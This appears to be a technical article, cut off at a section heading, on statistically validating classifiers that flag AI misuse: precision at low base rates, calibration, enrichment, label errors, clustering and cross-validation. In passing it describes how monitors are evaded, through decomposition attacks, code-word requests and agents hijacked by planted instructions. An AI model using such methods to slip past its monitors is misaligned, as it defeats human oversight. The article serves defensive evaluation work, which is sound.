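# Validating Rare-Event Misuse Classifiers: Test Designs and the Number of Positive Cases Needed

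## What a misuse classifier does and what its validation must show

A misuse classifier is a program that reads messages to or from an AI system and flags the few that request or contain seriously harmful material, such as working malware or instructions for making a chemical weapon. Companies that run large language models use these classifiers as a second safeguard because a model's training to refuse harmful requests can fail against a determined user. Validating a classifier means measuring how well it will work on new traffic. This is difficult mainly because misuse is rare. A test may contain hundreds of thousands of harmless items and only a few dozen harmful ones, and the figure people care about most, the share of misuse the classifier catches, depends entirely on those few dozen. Medical researchers face the same problem with rare outcomes such as suicide, and much of the statistical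 methodology for handling it comes from research on clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of an outcome.

### Kinds of classifier, and what a flag sets off

Some developers fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on examples of harmful and harmless text so that it can classify new text. Guard models such as Meta's Llama Guard 4 are made this way. They take a written policy and the text as input and output "safe" or "unsafe". Other developers prompt a general-purpose model to classify the text, without training it further. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared both approaches on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, with the prompted models rating suspicion from 1 to 10. A probe needs much less computation than either. It is a small classifier, sometimes little more than a weighted sum, whose input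 is the monitored model's internal activations, the numbers that model already computes as it processes the text. Google DeepMind already uses probes to detect cyber misuse of its Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026).

A classifier may read the prompt alone, the reply alone, or both together. A classifier that reads only the reply can miss misuse when a user asks for the answer in code words, because the reply can look innocent without the prompt. This is one reason Anthropic moved to classifiers that read both, as *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes.

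After a classifier flags an item, the system may refuse to answer, cut off the reply, pass the item to a slower and more accurate classifier, or queue it for human review. How many false alarms a company can tolerate depends on which of these it does. The timing of a flag can also matter, and a count of flagged transcripts doesn't measure it. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps. One of their better monitors flagged 93% of the harmful transcripts at some point, but its first flag fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal only about half the time at best. Most of the other first flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

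### The basic measures

An event, or positive case, is one item that is misuse under the written definition. The base rate is the share of all deployed traffic that is misuse. Recall (called sensitivity in medicine) is the share of events that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags. Precision (positive predictive value in medicine) is the share of flagged items that are misuse. Papers on language-model monitors sometimes use other terms. For example, *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) uses "miss rate" for one minus recall and "false alarm rate" for the false positive rate.

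Most classifiers produce a score, and the system flags items that score above an operating threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. Choosing it is a practical decision. In *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, Coley, Liao and colleagues (2023) studied a model that flags mental health patients at risk of suicide, and described how health systems choose the threshold. The health systems look at recall and precision at several candidate values, then at how many patients their staff can help. Companies with a fixed number of human reviewers face much the same constraint.

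### What the base rate does to precision

In a hypothetical example, developers test a classifier on 120 misuse exchanges from 40 accounts and on 200,000 benign exchanges. It flags 108 of the misuse exchanges and 200 of the benign ones, so its recall is 90% and its false positive rate is 0.1%. In deployment, 1 exchange in 10,000 is misuse.

| | Test set | One million deployed exchanges |
|---|---|---|
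| Events | 120 | 100 |
| Events flagged | 108 | 90 |
| Benign exchanges | 200,000 | 999,900 |
| Benign exchanges flagged | 200 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | 35% | about 8% |

The classifier has the same recall and false positive rate in both columns, but the difference in the mix of traffic lowers precision from 35% to 8%. If the developers had used 120 benign exchanges instead of 200,000, the same rates would have implied a precision of 99.9%. Whether 8% is acceptable depends on the consequence of a flag. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flagged exchange, reviewing all 1,090 takes about 91 hours and finds 90 events, which many companies would consider worthwhile. If each flag closes an account, 11 innocent users lose their accounts for every guilty user who does.

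With $\pi$ for the base rate, $R$ for recall and $F$ for the false positive rate, the general formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

The formula assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay the same when the base rate changes. If they do, the invented classifier has a precision of 47% when 1 exchange in 1,000 is misuse and 0.9% when 1 in 100,000 is. Since companies rarely know the base rate to within a factor of ten, it makes sense to state precision at several base rates. Plain accuracy, the share of all items the classifier gets right, is useless here because a program that never flags anything would be right 99.99% of the time.

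Measurements on real detectors show the same drop in precision. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studies a related problem, AI agents that follow instructions an attacker has planted in an email or a web page. It audits eleven earlier evaluations, in which attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test items. One of the paper's own detectors had a recall of 77% and a false positive rate of 19%. If 2% of sessions contain attacks, its precision is 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% do, its precision is 0.4%. Pramod and colleagues avoid precision and the F1 score (an average of precision and recall) for this reason, and report recall at a false positive rate of at most 10%. That allows a fair comparison between monitors on a benchmark, but a 10% false positive rate is far too high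 for detecting rare misuse in practice. If 1 exchange in 10,000 is misuse, a million exchanges would contain 100 misuse events and produce about 100,000 false alarms.

The false positive rate also depends on which benign items the testers chose. Abbasi and colleagues' detector flagged 12% of ordinary benign sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that resemble attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision was 11.7% against ordinary sessions only and 3.9% against hard negatives only. The rate can also differ between collections of ordinary traffic. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat, another such collection. If the invented classifier's false positive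 rate rose by the same factors, its precision would drop from 8% to between 2% and 4%.

### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is how well the scores separate events from benign items. Plotting recall against the false positive rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUC. The AUC equals the probability that a random event scores higher than a random benign item, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Neither the curve nor its area depends on the base rate. This makes them convenient for comparing classifiers, but they can be misleading about what share of alerts will be real events. The detector of Abbasi and colleagues, for example, had an AUC of 0.879 but a precision of 7.6%.

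Most of the area under the curve also lies at false positive rates too high for any company to use. If the scores of events and benign items follow normal curves with the same spread, an AUC of 0.95 corresponds to a recall of only about 22% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Reaching the invented classifier's 90% recall at that rate would require an AUC of about 0.999. Real scores need not follow normal curves, so these numbers are a rough guide, but a reported AUC of 0.95 does not establish whether the classifier catches much misuse at a usable threshold.

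Calibration is agreement between a score read as a probability and the observed frequency of events. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 30% of the items that score 0.3 are misuse. Discrimination depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by ten doesn't change the AUC, but it makes a calibrated classifier's probabilities ten times too low. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) describes a heart attack model that discriminated well but was poorly calibrated at higher predicted risks. Its developers fitted it to 2,188 patients, and Riley and colleagues applied it to 38,642 others to predict death within 30 days. The AUC was 0.81, and the total number of deaths was within about 1% of the prediction. But above a predicted risk of about 0.2, the model's probabilities were too high. The calibration slope was 0.72, where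 1 means the spread of predicted risks is right and a value below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

A misuse classifier can be miscalibrated because developers often train it on a mixture with far more misuse than real traffic contains. Suppose half the training items are misuse and the scores are well calibrated for that mixture. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 that an item is misuse. In traffic where 1 in 10,000 items is misuse, the starting odds are 1 to 9,999 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score means odds of 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%. This does no harm if the company only compares scores with a threshold that it has checked on real traffic, but it can mislead a reviewer who reads 0.9 as a 90% chance of misuse. Cunningham and colleagues use "calibrated" differently, to mean that they set the threshold to reach a chosen flag rate.

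### Training, tuning and optimism

Developers use training data to fit a classifier, and tuning data to choose among versions of it and set the threshold. They should not use test data for any of these steps. The term "validation" can be confusing because machine learning researchers usually call the tuning data the "validation set", while in medicine validation means the evaluation itself.

The separation is needed because a classifier can overfit, which means it picks up accidental features of its training data that will not recur in new data. If most of the misuse examples for training came from a handful of people writing in one style, the classifier may learn that style. Its apparent performance, measured on the data used to build it, will then be too high. The amount by which an estimate overstates performance on new data is called its optimism. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024),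 in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, showed how large optimism can be using data from a trauma trial of 20,207 patients, 3,089 of whom died within 28 days. They built a model to predict those deaths from 14 predictors, ten of which were noise. Fitted to all the patients, the model had an AUC of 0.815. When they fitted it to small samples of the patients and scored it on those same samples, the AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and averaged well above 0.815. The optimism shrank as the samples grew. Coley and colleagues add that optimism tends to be worse when events are few relative to the number of predictors and when the model is flexible, and a misuse classifier built on a language model usually has both problems.

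Tuning a classifier on test data inflates its measured performance, even if none of that data was used to train it. Pramod and colleagues first chose each monitor's threshold on the same transcripts they used to report how often its first flag came at the right time. When they chose the threshold on separate data instead, without retraining anything, that rate fell by about 0.12 on average for decomposition attacks with one of their models.

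### Internal, external and prospective validation

Internal validation estimates performance from the same body of data that the developers used to build the classifier, for example by setting aside a random part for testing. External validation uses data from elsewhere, such as another company's traffic or attacks by a red team (people hired to break the system) that contributed nothing to the training data. The tester applies the finished classifier without refitting it. *Preoperative Prediction of Difficult Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of surgical prediction models, points out that randomly splitting data from one source is internal validation, even when researchers call it external.

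The difference is sometimes large. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a systematic review of 45 studies of models that predict sepsis after abdominal surgery, reports that one model's AUC fell from 0.892 in internal testing to 0.782 in external validation. Another's fell from 0.78 to 0.60, and a third's barely changed (0.738 to 0.730). Only 15 of the 45 studies tested their main model on a later period, at another center or through independent investigators. Riley and colleagues would also ask how much the new data differ from the training data. Success on similar data shows that the result is reproducible, while success in a new setting, which is harder to achieve, is evidence that the classifier will transport.

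Prospective validation tests the classifier on data from a later period than its training data. Coley and colleagues built their suicide model on visits from 2009 to 2014 and tested it on visits from 2015 to 2017. Between the two periods, the share of visits with a depression questionnaire on record from the past year rose from 13.5% to 43.3%, and the rate of suicide fell from 24 to 19 per 100,000 visits. Misuse probably shifts faster than this, since attackers look for new methods once a classifier blocks the old ones. Later data do not provide an independent test if the developers watch the new traffic come in and adjust the threshold to suit it, because they are then using the test data for tuning.

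### Bias and chance

Collins and colleagues object to the phrase "a validated model" because it suggests approval when it means only that someone ran a study, perhaps a small one on convenient data. Readers who see a figure such as "90% recall" should check whether the test design gives an unbiased estimate for the intended use and whether the test included enough positive cases to estimate recall precisely. Meeting one of these conditions does not make up for failing the other.

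If the invented classifier's training data contained other exchanges from the same 40 accounts, the classifier may have learned those users' habits. In that case, 90% overstates its recall on new users, and testing ten times as many exchanges from the same accounts would only make the wrong estimate look more certain. Even if the accounts were entirely new to the classifier, the recall estimate depends only on the 120 events, not on the 200,000 benign exchanges. One more miss would lower recall by 0.8 percentage points, compared with ten points in a test with ten events. The 120 events also provide less evidence than 120 independent ones would, because the classifier will probably catch all or none of three versions of one request from the same user.

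## Defining, collecting and counting the positive cases

Before splitting data into training and test sets, developers have to define what counts as an event and a flag, find enough events, decide which of the remaining items to label, and work out how many of the events are independent. These decisions can change the reported recall and false positive rate several-fold, even when the classifier stays the same.

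### What counts as an event

An event definition has to name a unit, such as a message, an exchange, a conversation or an account. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested classifiers that check each action a coding agent proposes, such as a shell command, against 23 rules about hazards like permanently deleting data. One classifier, Jev 1.14, had a false positive rate of 2.49% when each action-rule pair counted as one item. But each action has 23 chances of a false alarm, so 30.6% of harmless actions set off at least one rule. Users would notice the 30.6%, since a single match can interrupt their work. A misuse classifier that scores each exchange against a list of harm categories has the same problem.

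Sometimes a report counts positive cases in the wrong unit, and readers can't work out the count in the right one. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, discussed in Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), reported that 4 of 328 test prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones among all 1,640. So 1.2% of prompts led to a harmful response, but the share of responses that were harmful could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%.

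The definition also has to specify whether a harmful request counts as a positive case when the model refuses it. Pramod and colleagues found that monitors flag a large share of users whose harmful request the model was about to refuse. These flags are correct if the event is defined as a harmful request, but they are false alarms if it is defined as harm done. A team that bans abusive accounts would probably want the first definition, while a team that looks for leaked weapons instructions would probably want the second.

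Some items will be impossible to label. Beno marked a label "unknown" when the proposed action alone didn't contain enough evidence to decide, and excluded 1.5% of the labels on the main test set because they were unknown or for other reasons. When a classifier failed to return an answer on a known hazard, Beno counted a miss, which seems right because the hazard went undetected. Leaving out unclear items probably makes a test easier, so recall is worth calculating both with and without them. If the invented classifier's test data also contained 12 unclear exchanges and it flagged 3 of them, its recall would be 90% without them and 84% with all 12 counted as events.

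### What counts as a flag

Many systems have more than two outcomes. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own system, CASCADE, in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*. CASCADE screens text before it reaches a language model connected to outside tools, and can allow the text, deny it, or refer it to a human reviewer. They ran it on 3,479 attacks and 1,521 benign texts, once unchanged and once with a local language model that could turn referrals into denials. They calculated the results with and without counting referrals as flags.

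| | Without the review model | With the review model |
|---|---|---|
| Texts referred to a human | 3,424 | 1,932 |
| Texts denied | 51 | 1,543 |
| False positive rate, referrals count as flags | 11.70% | 11.70% |
| False positive rate, only denials count | 1.51% | 4.73% |
| Recall, referrals count as flags | 94.77% | 94.77% |
| Recall, only denials count | 0.80% | 42.28% |

Without the review model, the false positive rate on the same run is either 11.70% or 1.51%, depending on how referrals to a human are counted. A paper that quoted the recall of 94.77% next to the false positive rate of 1.51% would be mixing the two ways of counting, and the system doesn't achieve that combination under either one. Neither matching pair of numbers makes it obvious that the system sends 68.5% of all texts to a human, which few companies could afford. The review model changes what happens to 1,492 texts,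 but recall and the false positive rate don't show this when referrals count as flags. It makes sense to publish the number of items in each final state alongside these two rates.

A further problem with the 1.51% is that the part of CASCADE that looks for attacks in the input denied none of the 23 benign texts it consists of. A filter designed for the model's output denied them, because the system had mistakenly run it on the first 100 characters of the input. The filter reacted to words such as "password", and one of the 23 texts was a question about resetting a forgotten password. Of the 51 denials, 24 occurred among the first 48 texts of the run, while the system was still adjusting its thresholds. In 12 of those 24 cases, the system later referred an identical text instead of denying it. The authors found all this because they had recorded the decision on every item.

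### Where events come from

Labelled traffic is the most realistic source of events, but it leaves out those nobody noticed. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes Pinterest's system for estimating how often users see prohibited content. The system doesn't rely on user reports because people under-report many harms and some don't report content they were looking for. Under-reporting is probably worse for chatbots, where usually only the person who asked for a harmful reply sees it. Privacy can also rule out real traffic, which is why Beno used invented actions.

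Red-team exercises supply attacks that are events by construction and can include methods that no user has tried yet. But they don't reproduce the mix of attacks in deployment. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.19 against each other and 0.055 against the real queries. The benchmarks therefore differ from ordinary traffic, but it is unknown whether they resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

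Developers can also have a language model write the events. This is inexpensive and can cover harms too rare to collect, but it misses kinds of events that the model doesn't tend to generate. Pramod and colleagues took harmful tasks from published datasets and had an open-weight model write every agent message and tool output, so their transcripts contain no real users or tools. In Beno's dataset, GPT-6 wrote and labelled 2,643 actions, and Claude Opus 5.5 labelled them again without seeing the first labels. The two models agreed on 99.9% of labels, which is evidence that the labels are consistent but doesn't establish that the actions resemble those of real agents.

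Templates in synthetic data can make a classifier look better than it is if they reveal which class a text belongs to. In the CASCADE test data, 65.6% of the items were texts inside one of five fixed wrappers, four used only for attacks and one only for benign texts. A rule based only on the wrapper caught 72.8% of all attacks with no false positives, outperforming a detector with 93 hand-written patterns. Most of the texts also appeared without their wrappers, so Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş could compare the two forms. CASCADE flagged 21.2% of benign texts on their own but 3.2% of the same texts inside the wrapper. For attacks, wrapping raised the share flagged from 86% to 98%. On distinct, unwrapped texts, recall was 85.8% instead of 94.8%, and the false positive rate was 21.1% instead of 11.7%. Developers can avoid this problem by using the same templates for both classes. They should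 also report recall separately for each source of events, because a pooled figure depends on how many events each source supplied.

### Enriching the test set

A random sample of traffic would contain too few events to be useful, so developers usually enrich the test set by including a much larger share of events than the traffic contains. If the sampled events and benign items are each representative of their class, enrichment doesn't bias recall, the false positive rate or the AUC, because these don't depend on the proportion of events. Precision does depend on that proportion, so developers have to recompute it for the real base rate.

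The formula in the previous section is one way to estimate precision in the full traffic. Another is to weight each item by $1/\pi_i$, where $\pi_i$ is the probability that item $i$ entered the sample. Suppose the 120 events in the running example were all the misuse in 1.2 million exchanges, and the 200,000 benign exchanges were a random sample of the rest. Each sampled benign exchange then represents six benign exchanges in the full traffic, so the 200 false alarms become 1,200. Precision is 108/1,308, or about 8%, as before.

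Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026), in *AMLworld-Compact*, applied such weights to simulated bank transactions, of which 0.12% were money laundering. They kept all 1,251 illicit transactions from a test set of about a million and sampled two benign ones for each. Flagging every transaction gives a precision of 33.3% on this sample and 0.123% on the full test set, which is the base rate. Seven language models had precisions of 32% to 34% on the sample. After weighting, their precision was between 0.94 and 1.03 times the base rate, about the same as flagging everything. Recall needed no correction because the sample included every illicit transaction. The false positive rate would need weights because they had deliberately kept the benign transactions that other detectors scored as most suspicious.

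Enrichment biases recall when developers find the events using a feature that also makes them easy for the classifier to detect. *Surrogate-guided sampling designs for classification of rare outcomes* (Tan and Heagerty, 2019) studies medical records selected for labelling using a surrogate, such as a diagnosis code or keyword. In one example, 10% of records are cases, and the surrogate is present in 40% of cases and 5% of the other records. Labelling 250 records with the surrogate and 250 without it yields 134 cases on average, while simple random sampling would need 1,340 labels to find as many.

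But about 118 of those 134 cases (88%) have the surrogate, compared with 40% of all cases. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of the cases with the surrogate and 50% of the cases without it. Its true recall is 68%, but its unweighted recall on the sample is about 90%. Weighting each case by $1/\pi_i$ removes this bias. For the AUC, Tan and Heagerty weight each pair of one case and one non-case by the product of their two weights. In their simulations, this gave unbiased estimates once the sample exceeded about 150 records. Sampling three records with the surrogate for every one without it made the estimates noticeably more variable, probably because a few records then had very large weights.

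### When only flagged items have labels

Companies often label only the items their classifier flagged, since reviewers look at those anyway. These labels are enough to calculate precision but not recall, because every event the classifier missed is among the unlabelled items. If the labels come from an older classifier's flags, a new classifier's measured recall will be too high if the two tend to miss the same events. Weighting the sample can't correct this, because the unflagged items had no chance of being selected.

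The remedy is to label a sample of the unflagged items too. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, examines every report that a keyword screen flags and a large random sample of the rest, and adds the two parts together. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), on the safety of a mental health chatbot, had clinicians review 600 conversations drawn at random, regardless of the classifier's output. The resulting upper bound on missed cases is 3 divided by 600, or 0.5% of conversations. This bound is far too loose for rarer harms. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a million conversations contain 100 events, but the bound would allow for 5,000 missed ones.

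The sample has to actually be random. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a human audit covered the first part of a list that turned out not to be in random order. Five of the list's seven true positives were in its first 22 rows, so the audit's agreement figures don't apply to the whole list.

When misuse is very rare, a simple random sample of unflagged items contains almost no positive cases. In the running example, the classifier misses 10 of the 100 events in a million deployed exchanges. If reviewers label a random 10,000 of the 998,910 unflagged exchanges, they have about a 90% chance of finding none of the missed events, and might conclude that recall is 100%.

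Sampling high-scoring items more often improves the odds. Suppose 8 of the 10 missed events are among the 10,000 unflagged exchanges with the highest scores. Reviewers label a random half of those 10,000, and 5,000 of the remaining 988,910. On average they find 4 of the 8 high-scoring events. Each had a one-in-two chance of selection, so each counts as two. The general formula, which *TriDrive* (2026) uses for a system that warns drivers of danger, is

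$$\hat R = \frac{\sum_i w_i E_i D_i}{\sum_i w_i E_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\pi_i},$$

where $E_i$ is 1 if item $i$ is an event and $D_i$ is 1 if the classifier flagged it. Here it gives 90/98, or 92%, which is close to the true 90%.

Each of the two low-scoring events had a 1 in 198 chance of selection, so reviewers find neither about 99% of the time. If they find one, it counts as 198 events and estimated recall drops to 30%. The estimated number of missed events is right on average over many samples, but a single sample gives a recall that is either slightly too high or far too low. A standard diagnostic for this problem is $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, the number of equally weighted items that would be about as informative. It is about 2 for the 95 events found when the sample includes one of the low-scoring events.

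Every unflagged item still needs some chance of selection. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026), on database queries that use language models, sets a minimum probability for each record for this reason. Without one, events that always score low never enter the sample, and the recall estimate is biased with no sign that anything is wrong. Dobi and colleagues draw each item with probability proportional to

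$$w_j = C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma} + \epsilon),$$

where $C_j$ is the number of times users saw the item, $s_j$ is its risk score, $\nu$ and $\gamma$ control how strongly each counts, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that keeps every item in play. (These $w_j$ are sampling weights; the estimate later divides by the resulting probability.) At Pinterest, using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample 6 to 11 times. In a simulation, moving from $\gamma=0$ to $\gamma=1$ narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but $\gamma=4$ made it 2.9 times wider than $\gamma=1$. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest $\gamma$ that yields enough violations.

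### Labelling errors among benign items

When events are rare, benign items mislabelled as misuse can outnumber them. Suppose a labeller recognizes all 120 events in the running example's test set but also labels 0.1% of the 200,000 benign exchanges as misuse. The test set then has 320 labelled events, 200 of which are harmless.

The effect on measured recall depends on whether the labeller and the classifier make the same mistakes. Suppose the classifier's true recall is 90%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the classifier flags almost none of the 200 false events, and its measured recall is 108/320, or 34%. If the labeller mislabelled exactly the 200 exchanges that the classifier wrongly flagged, measured recall is 308/320, or 96%, and the classifier appears to have no false positives. The second case is more worrying because developers have no reason to doubt a good result, and a milder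 form of it could easily occur if the labeller and the classifier are similar language models.

Dobi and colleagues give the general relation. If the true share of violations is $\theta$, and the labeller has recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, the measured share is

$$\theta^{(L)} = r\theta + f(1-\theta).$$

With $\theta$ and $f$ both at 0.1%, about half the measured violations are false. A labeller that misses 10% of violations lowers the measured share by only a tenth, so for rare events a labeller's false positives do much more damage than its misses. Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction,

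$$\theta = \frac{\theta^{(L)} - f}{r - f}.$$

When events are very rare, this correction is sensitive to small errors in $f$, the labeller's false positive rate. Suppose $r$ is 1 and the measured share is 0.11%. The true share is about 0.02% if $f$ is 0.09%, about 0.01% if $f$ is 0.10%, and zero if $f$ is 0.11%. Few developers know $f$ to within a hundredth of a percentage point. *Counting the Uncounted* therefore corrects for classifier error only among the flagged reports, where true cases are common enough for the correction to work.

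For a test set, it is simpler to have people check every item labelled as an event, which in this example means reading 320 exchanges instead of 200,120. They should also check the classifier's apparent false positives, because labellers miss events too. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş read eight of CASCADE's false positives, chosen at random, and found that one had been mislabelled and was in fact a request for software to hijack a vehicle's controls.

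### The effective number of events

The 120 events in the running example come from 40 accounts, and exchanges from one account tend to resemble each other. The usual way to allow for this is the design effect,

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of items per cluster (here, events per account) and $\rho$ is their correlation, the share of the total variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clusters. If catching one request from an account tells us nothing about the others, $\rho$ is 0. If the classifier always catches all of an account's requests or none, $\rho$ is 1, and each account counts as a single observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out. Dividing the number of events by the design effect gives the effective number of events.

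With $m=3$ and an assumed $\rho$ of 0.5, the design effect is 2, so the 120 events are equivalent to 60 independent ones. According to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), a confidence interval widens by a factor of the square root of the design effect, which makes it about 41% wider here.

The 0.5 is a guess, and developers should estimate $\rho$ from their own data where they can. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, measured a $\rho$ of 0.258 among answers to the same prompt. With 20 answers per prompt, the design effect was 5.90, so 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones. The same $\rho$ would give 79 effective events in the running example. For a given $\rho$, larger clusters reduce the effective sample size more. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per cluster,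 even a $\rho$ of 0.1 gives a design effect of 3.4.

When clusters differ in size, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* suggests using the average for $m$. This is reasonable if the sizes are similar, but in misuse data they often won't be. Suppose one account produced 81 of the 120 events and the other 39 accounts produced one each. The average cluster size is still 3, but most events belong to a much larger cluster. Weighting each cluster's size by its number of events gives $m=55$, a design effect of 28, and only about 4 effective events.

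The account may not be the right cluster either. If 40 users all copied their prompts from five jailbreaks posted online, the jailbreak is a better cluster. When a red-team expert adapts each prompt to the result of the last, Kaur treats the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts. However they define clusters, developers should put each one entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data.

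### Resampling whole clusters

The cluster bootstrap allows for correlation within accounts without an estimate of $\rho$. In the running example, developers draw 40 accounts at random with replacement, so some accounts appear more than once and others not at all. They calculate recall on all the exchanges from the drawn accounts, then repeat the draw and calculation perhaps 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the recall values is the 95% confidence interval. Drawing individual exchanges instead would ignore the correlation within accounts and make the interval too narrow.

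Beno used this method with 2,000 resamples. The main test set had 1,610 positive labels, but they came from only 44 families, each a group of actions generated from one scenario. An action that broke several rules could also supply several positives. Resampling whole families accounts for both kinds of dependence. When Beno added examples and counterexamples to the rules, the share of harmless actions that Jev 1.14 interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%, a drop of 25.8 percentage points with an interval from 13.2 to 40.8. Treating the 252 harmless actions as independent would have given an interval at most about 13 points wide instead of nearly 28. Beno compared both versions of the rules on the same resampled families, so a family that was hard for both didn't distort the comparison.

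How much the interval widens depends on the classifier as well as the data. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş traced their 5,000 texts to at most 1,286 independent groups, each containing a text and its copies and wrapped versions. Resampling whole groups nearly doubled the width of the pattern-based detector's recall interval, from 59.4–62.7% to 58.1–64.0%. For the full system on the same texts, the interval widened by only about a third. A value of $\rho$ measured for one classifier is therefore only a rough guide to the value for another.

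The method is less reliable with few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters for a related method, cluster-robust standard errors, which tend to be too small with fewer clusters. It adds that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests designed to have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. The running example has 40 accounts, and Beno's second test set had 16 families, so their intervals may well be somewhat too narrow. If a classifier catches every event in the test, every resample has a recall of 100% and the interval has zero width, so developers need an interval formula instead.

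## Choosing between a held-out test set, cross-validation and the bootstrap

Developers who still have to train their classifier need events for both training and testing. A held-out test set divides the data once, into a training part and a test part. Cross-validation divides the data several times, so every event is used for both training and testing, but never for the same model. Bootstrap optimism correction trains and tests on all the data, then subtracts an estimate of how much testing on the training data inflates the result. Statisticians have disagreed for more than twenty years about which to use, and the choice matters most when events are few. Suppose the 120 events in the running example are all the misuse data the developers have for both training and testing.

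### A held-out test set

To create a held-out test set, the developers randomly assign each account to a training part or a test part. They choose the settings, fit the classifier and fix the threshold using only the training part, then score the test part once. This estimates the performance of one finished classifier, which is usually what a company wants to know.

This holds only if they deploy that classifier unchanged. Some teams retrain on all the data after the test to use every event. The retrained classifier will probably be slightly better, but nobody has tested it, and the test result is now evidence about the training procedure rather than the classifier they deploy. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, show that retraining also adds variation that the confidence interval omits, though they consider the effect too small to worry about in practice.

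Collins and colleagues generally advise against random splits. They drew samples of different sizes from their trauma trial, fitted the model to 70% of each sample and tested it on the other 30%. The smallest samples had 200 patients, which left 60 for testing, of whom only about 9 would have died. In small samples, the test AUC varied widely and tended to fall well below the AUC of a model fitted to the whole trial. In very large samples, the model performed nearly the same on the training and test parts. They conclude that splitting is harmful in small datasets and unnecessary in large ones. They also warn that researchers who dislike a result can split the data again until they get a better one. Developers can prevent this by fixing the split before they train anything.

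### Cross-validation

In five-fold cross-validation, the developers divide the 40 accounts into five groups of eight. They train a model on four groups, with about 96 events, and score the fifth, with about 24. They repeat this until each group has been the test group once. Each of the 120 events then has a score from a model that was not trained on its account. The developers can calculate performance within each group and average the five results, or pool the scores and calculate performance once. This choice can cause errors when events are few. They then train the classifier they will deploy on all the data and discard the five earlier models. Collins and colleagues recommend five or ten groups and suggest repeating the procedure with new random divisions, because a single division can give an unusually high or low result by chance.

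The models that cross-validation tests have slightly less training data than the one that goes into use. According to the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), with $N$ items and $k$ groups, cross-validation estimates the average error of the training procedure on datasets of size

$$N' = N - \frac{N}{k}.$$

More data generally makes a model better, and cross-validation trains each model on only part of the data, so its estimate is usually a little pessimistic. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) measured this in a simulation with 90 observations, where each model trained on 80. The average cross-validated error was 0.859, compared with a true average of 0.851 for models trained on all 90. This difference was negligible compared with how much the estimate varied between datasets. Bates and colleagues point out that the difference can be larger for models that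 select a few useful inputs from many, because such models can behave quite differently with slightly less data.

Cross-validation also reveals little about whether the final model is better or worse than the average model its training procedure produces. For ordinary linear regression, Bates and colleagues proved that once the inputs are fixed, the cross-validation estimate is independent of the final model's true error. Two teams with the same inputs but different random noise in their outcomes could therefore swap cross-validation results and learn just as much about their own models. The estimate is still useful because most models perform close to their procedure's average when there are many observations per parameter. But a company that needs evidence about one particular model has to test that model directly.

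The usual formula for a confidence interval also makes the interval too narrow in cross-validation. It assumes that errors are independent, but each item serves in both training and testing, so errors in different groups are correlated. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 observations with 1,000 inputs, of which only four mattered. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended rate. No formula can give an unbiased estimate of the variance from a single run of cross-validation. Bates and colleagues instead repeat cross-validation inside the training parts to measure the variation directly, which takes much more computation.

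### Bootstrap optimism correction

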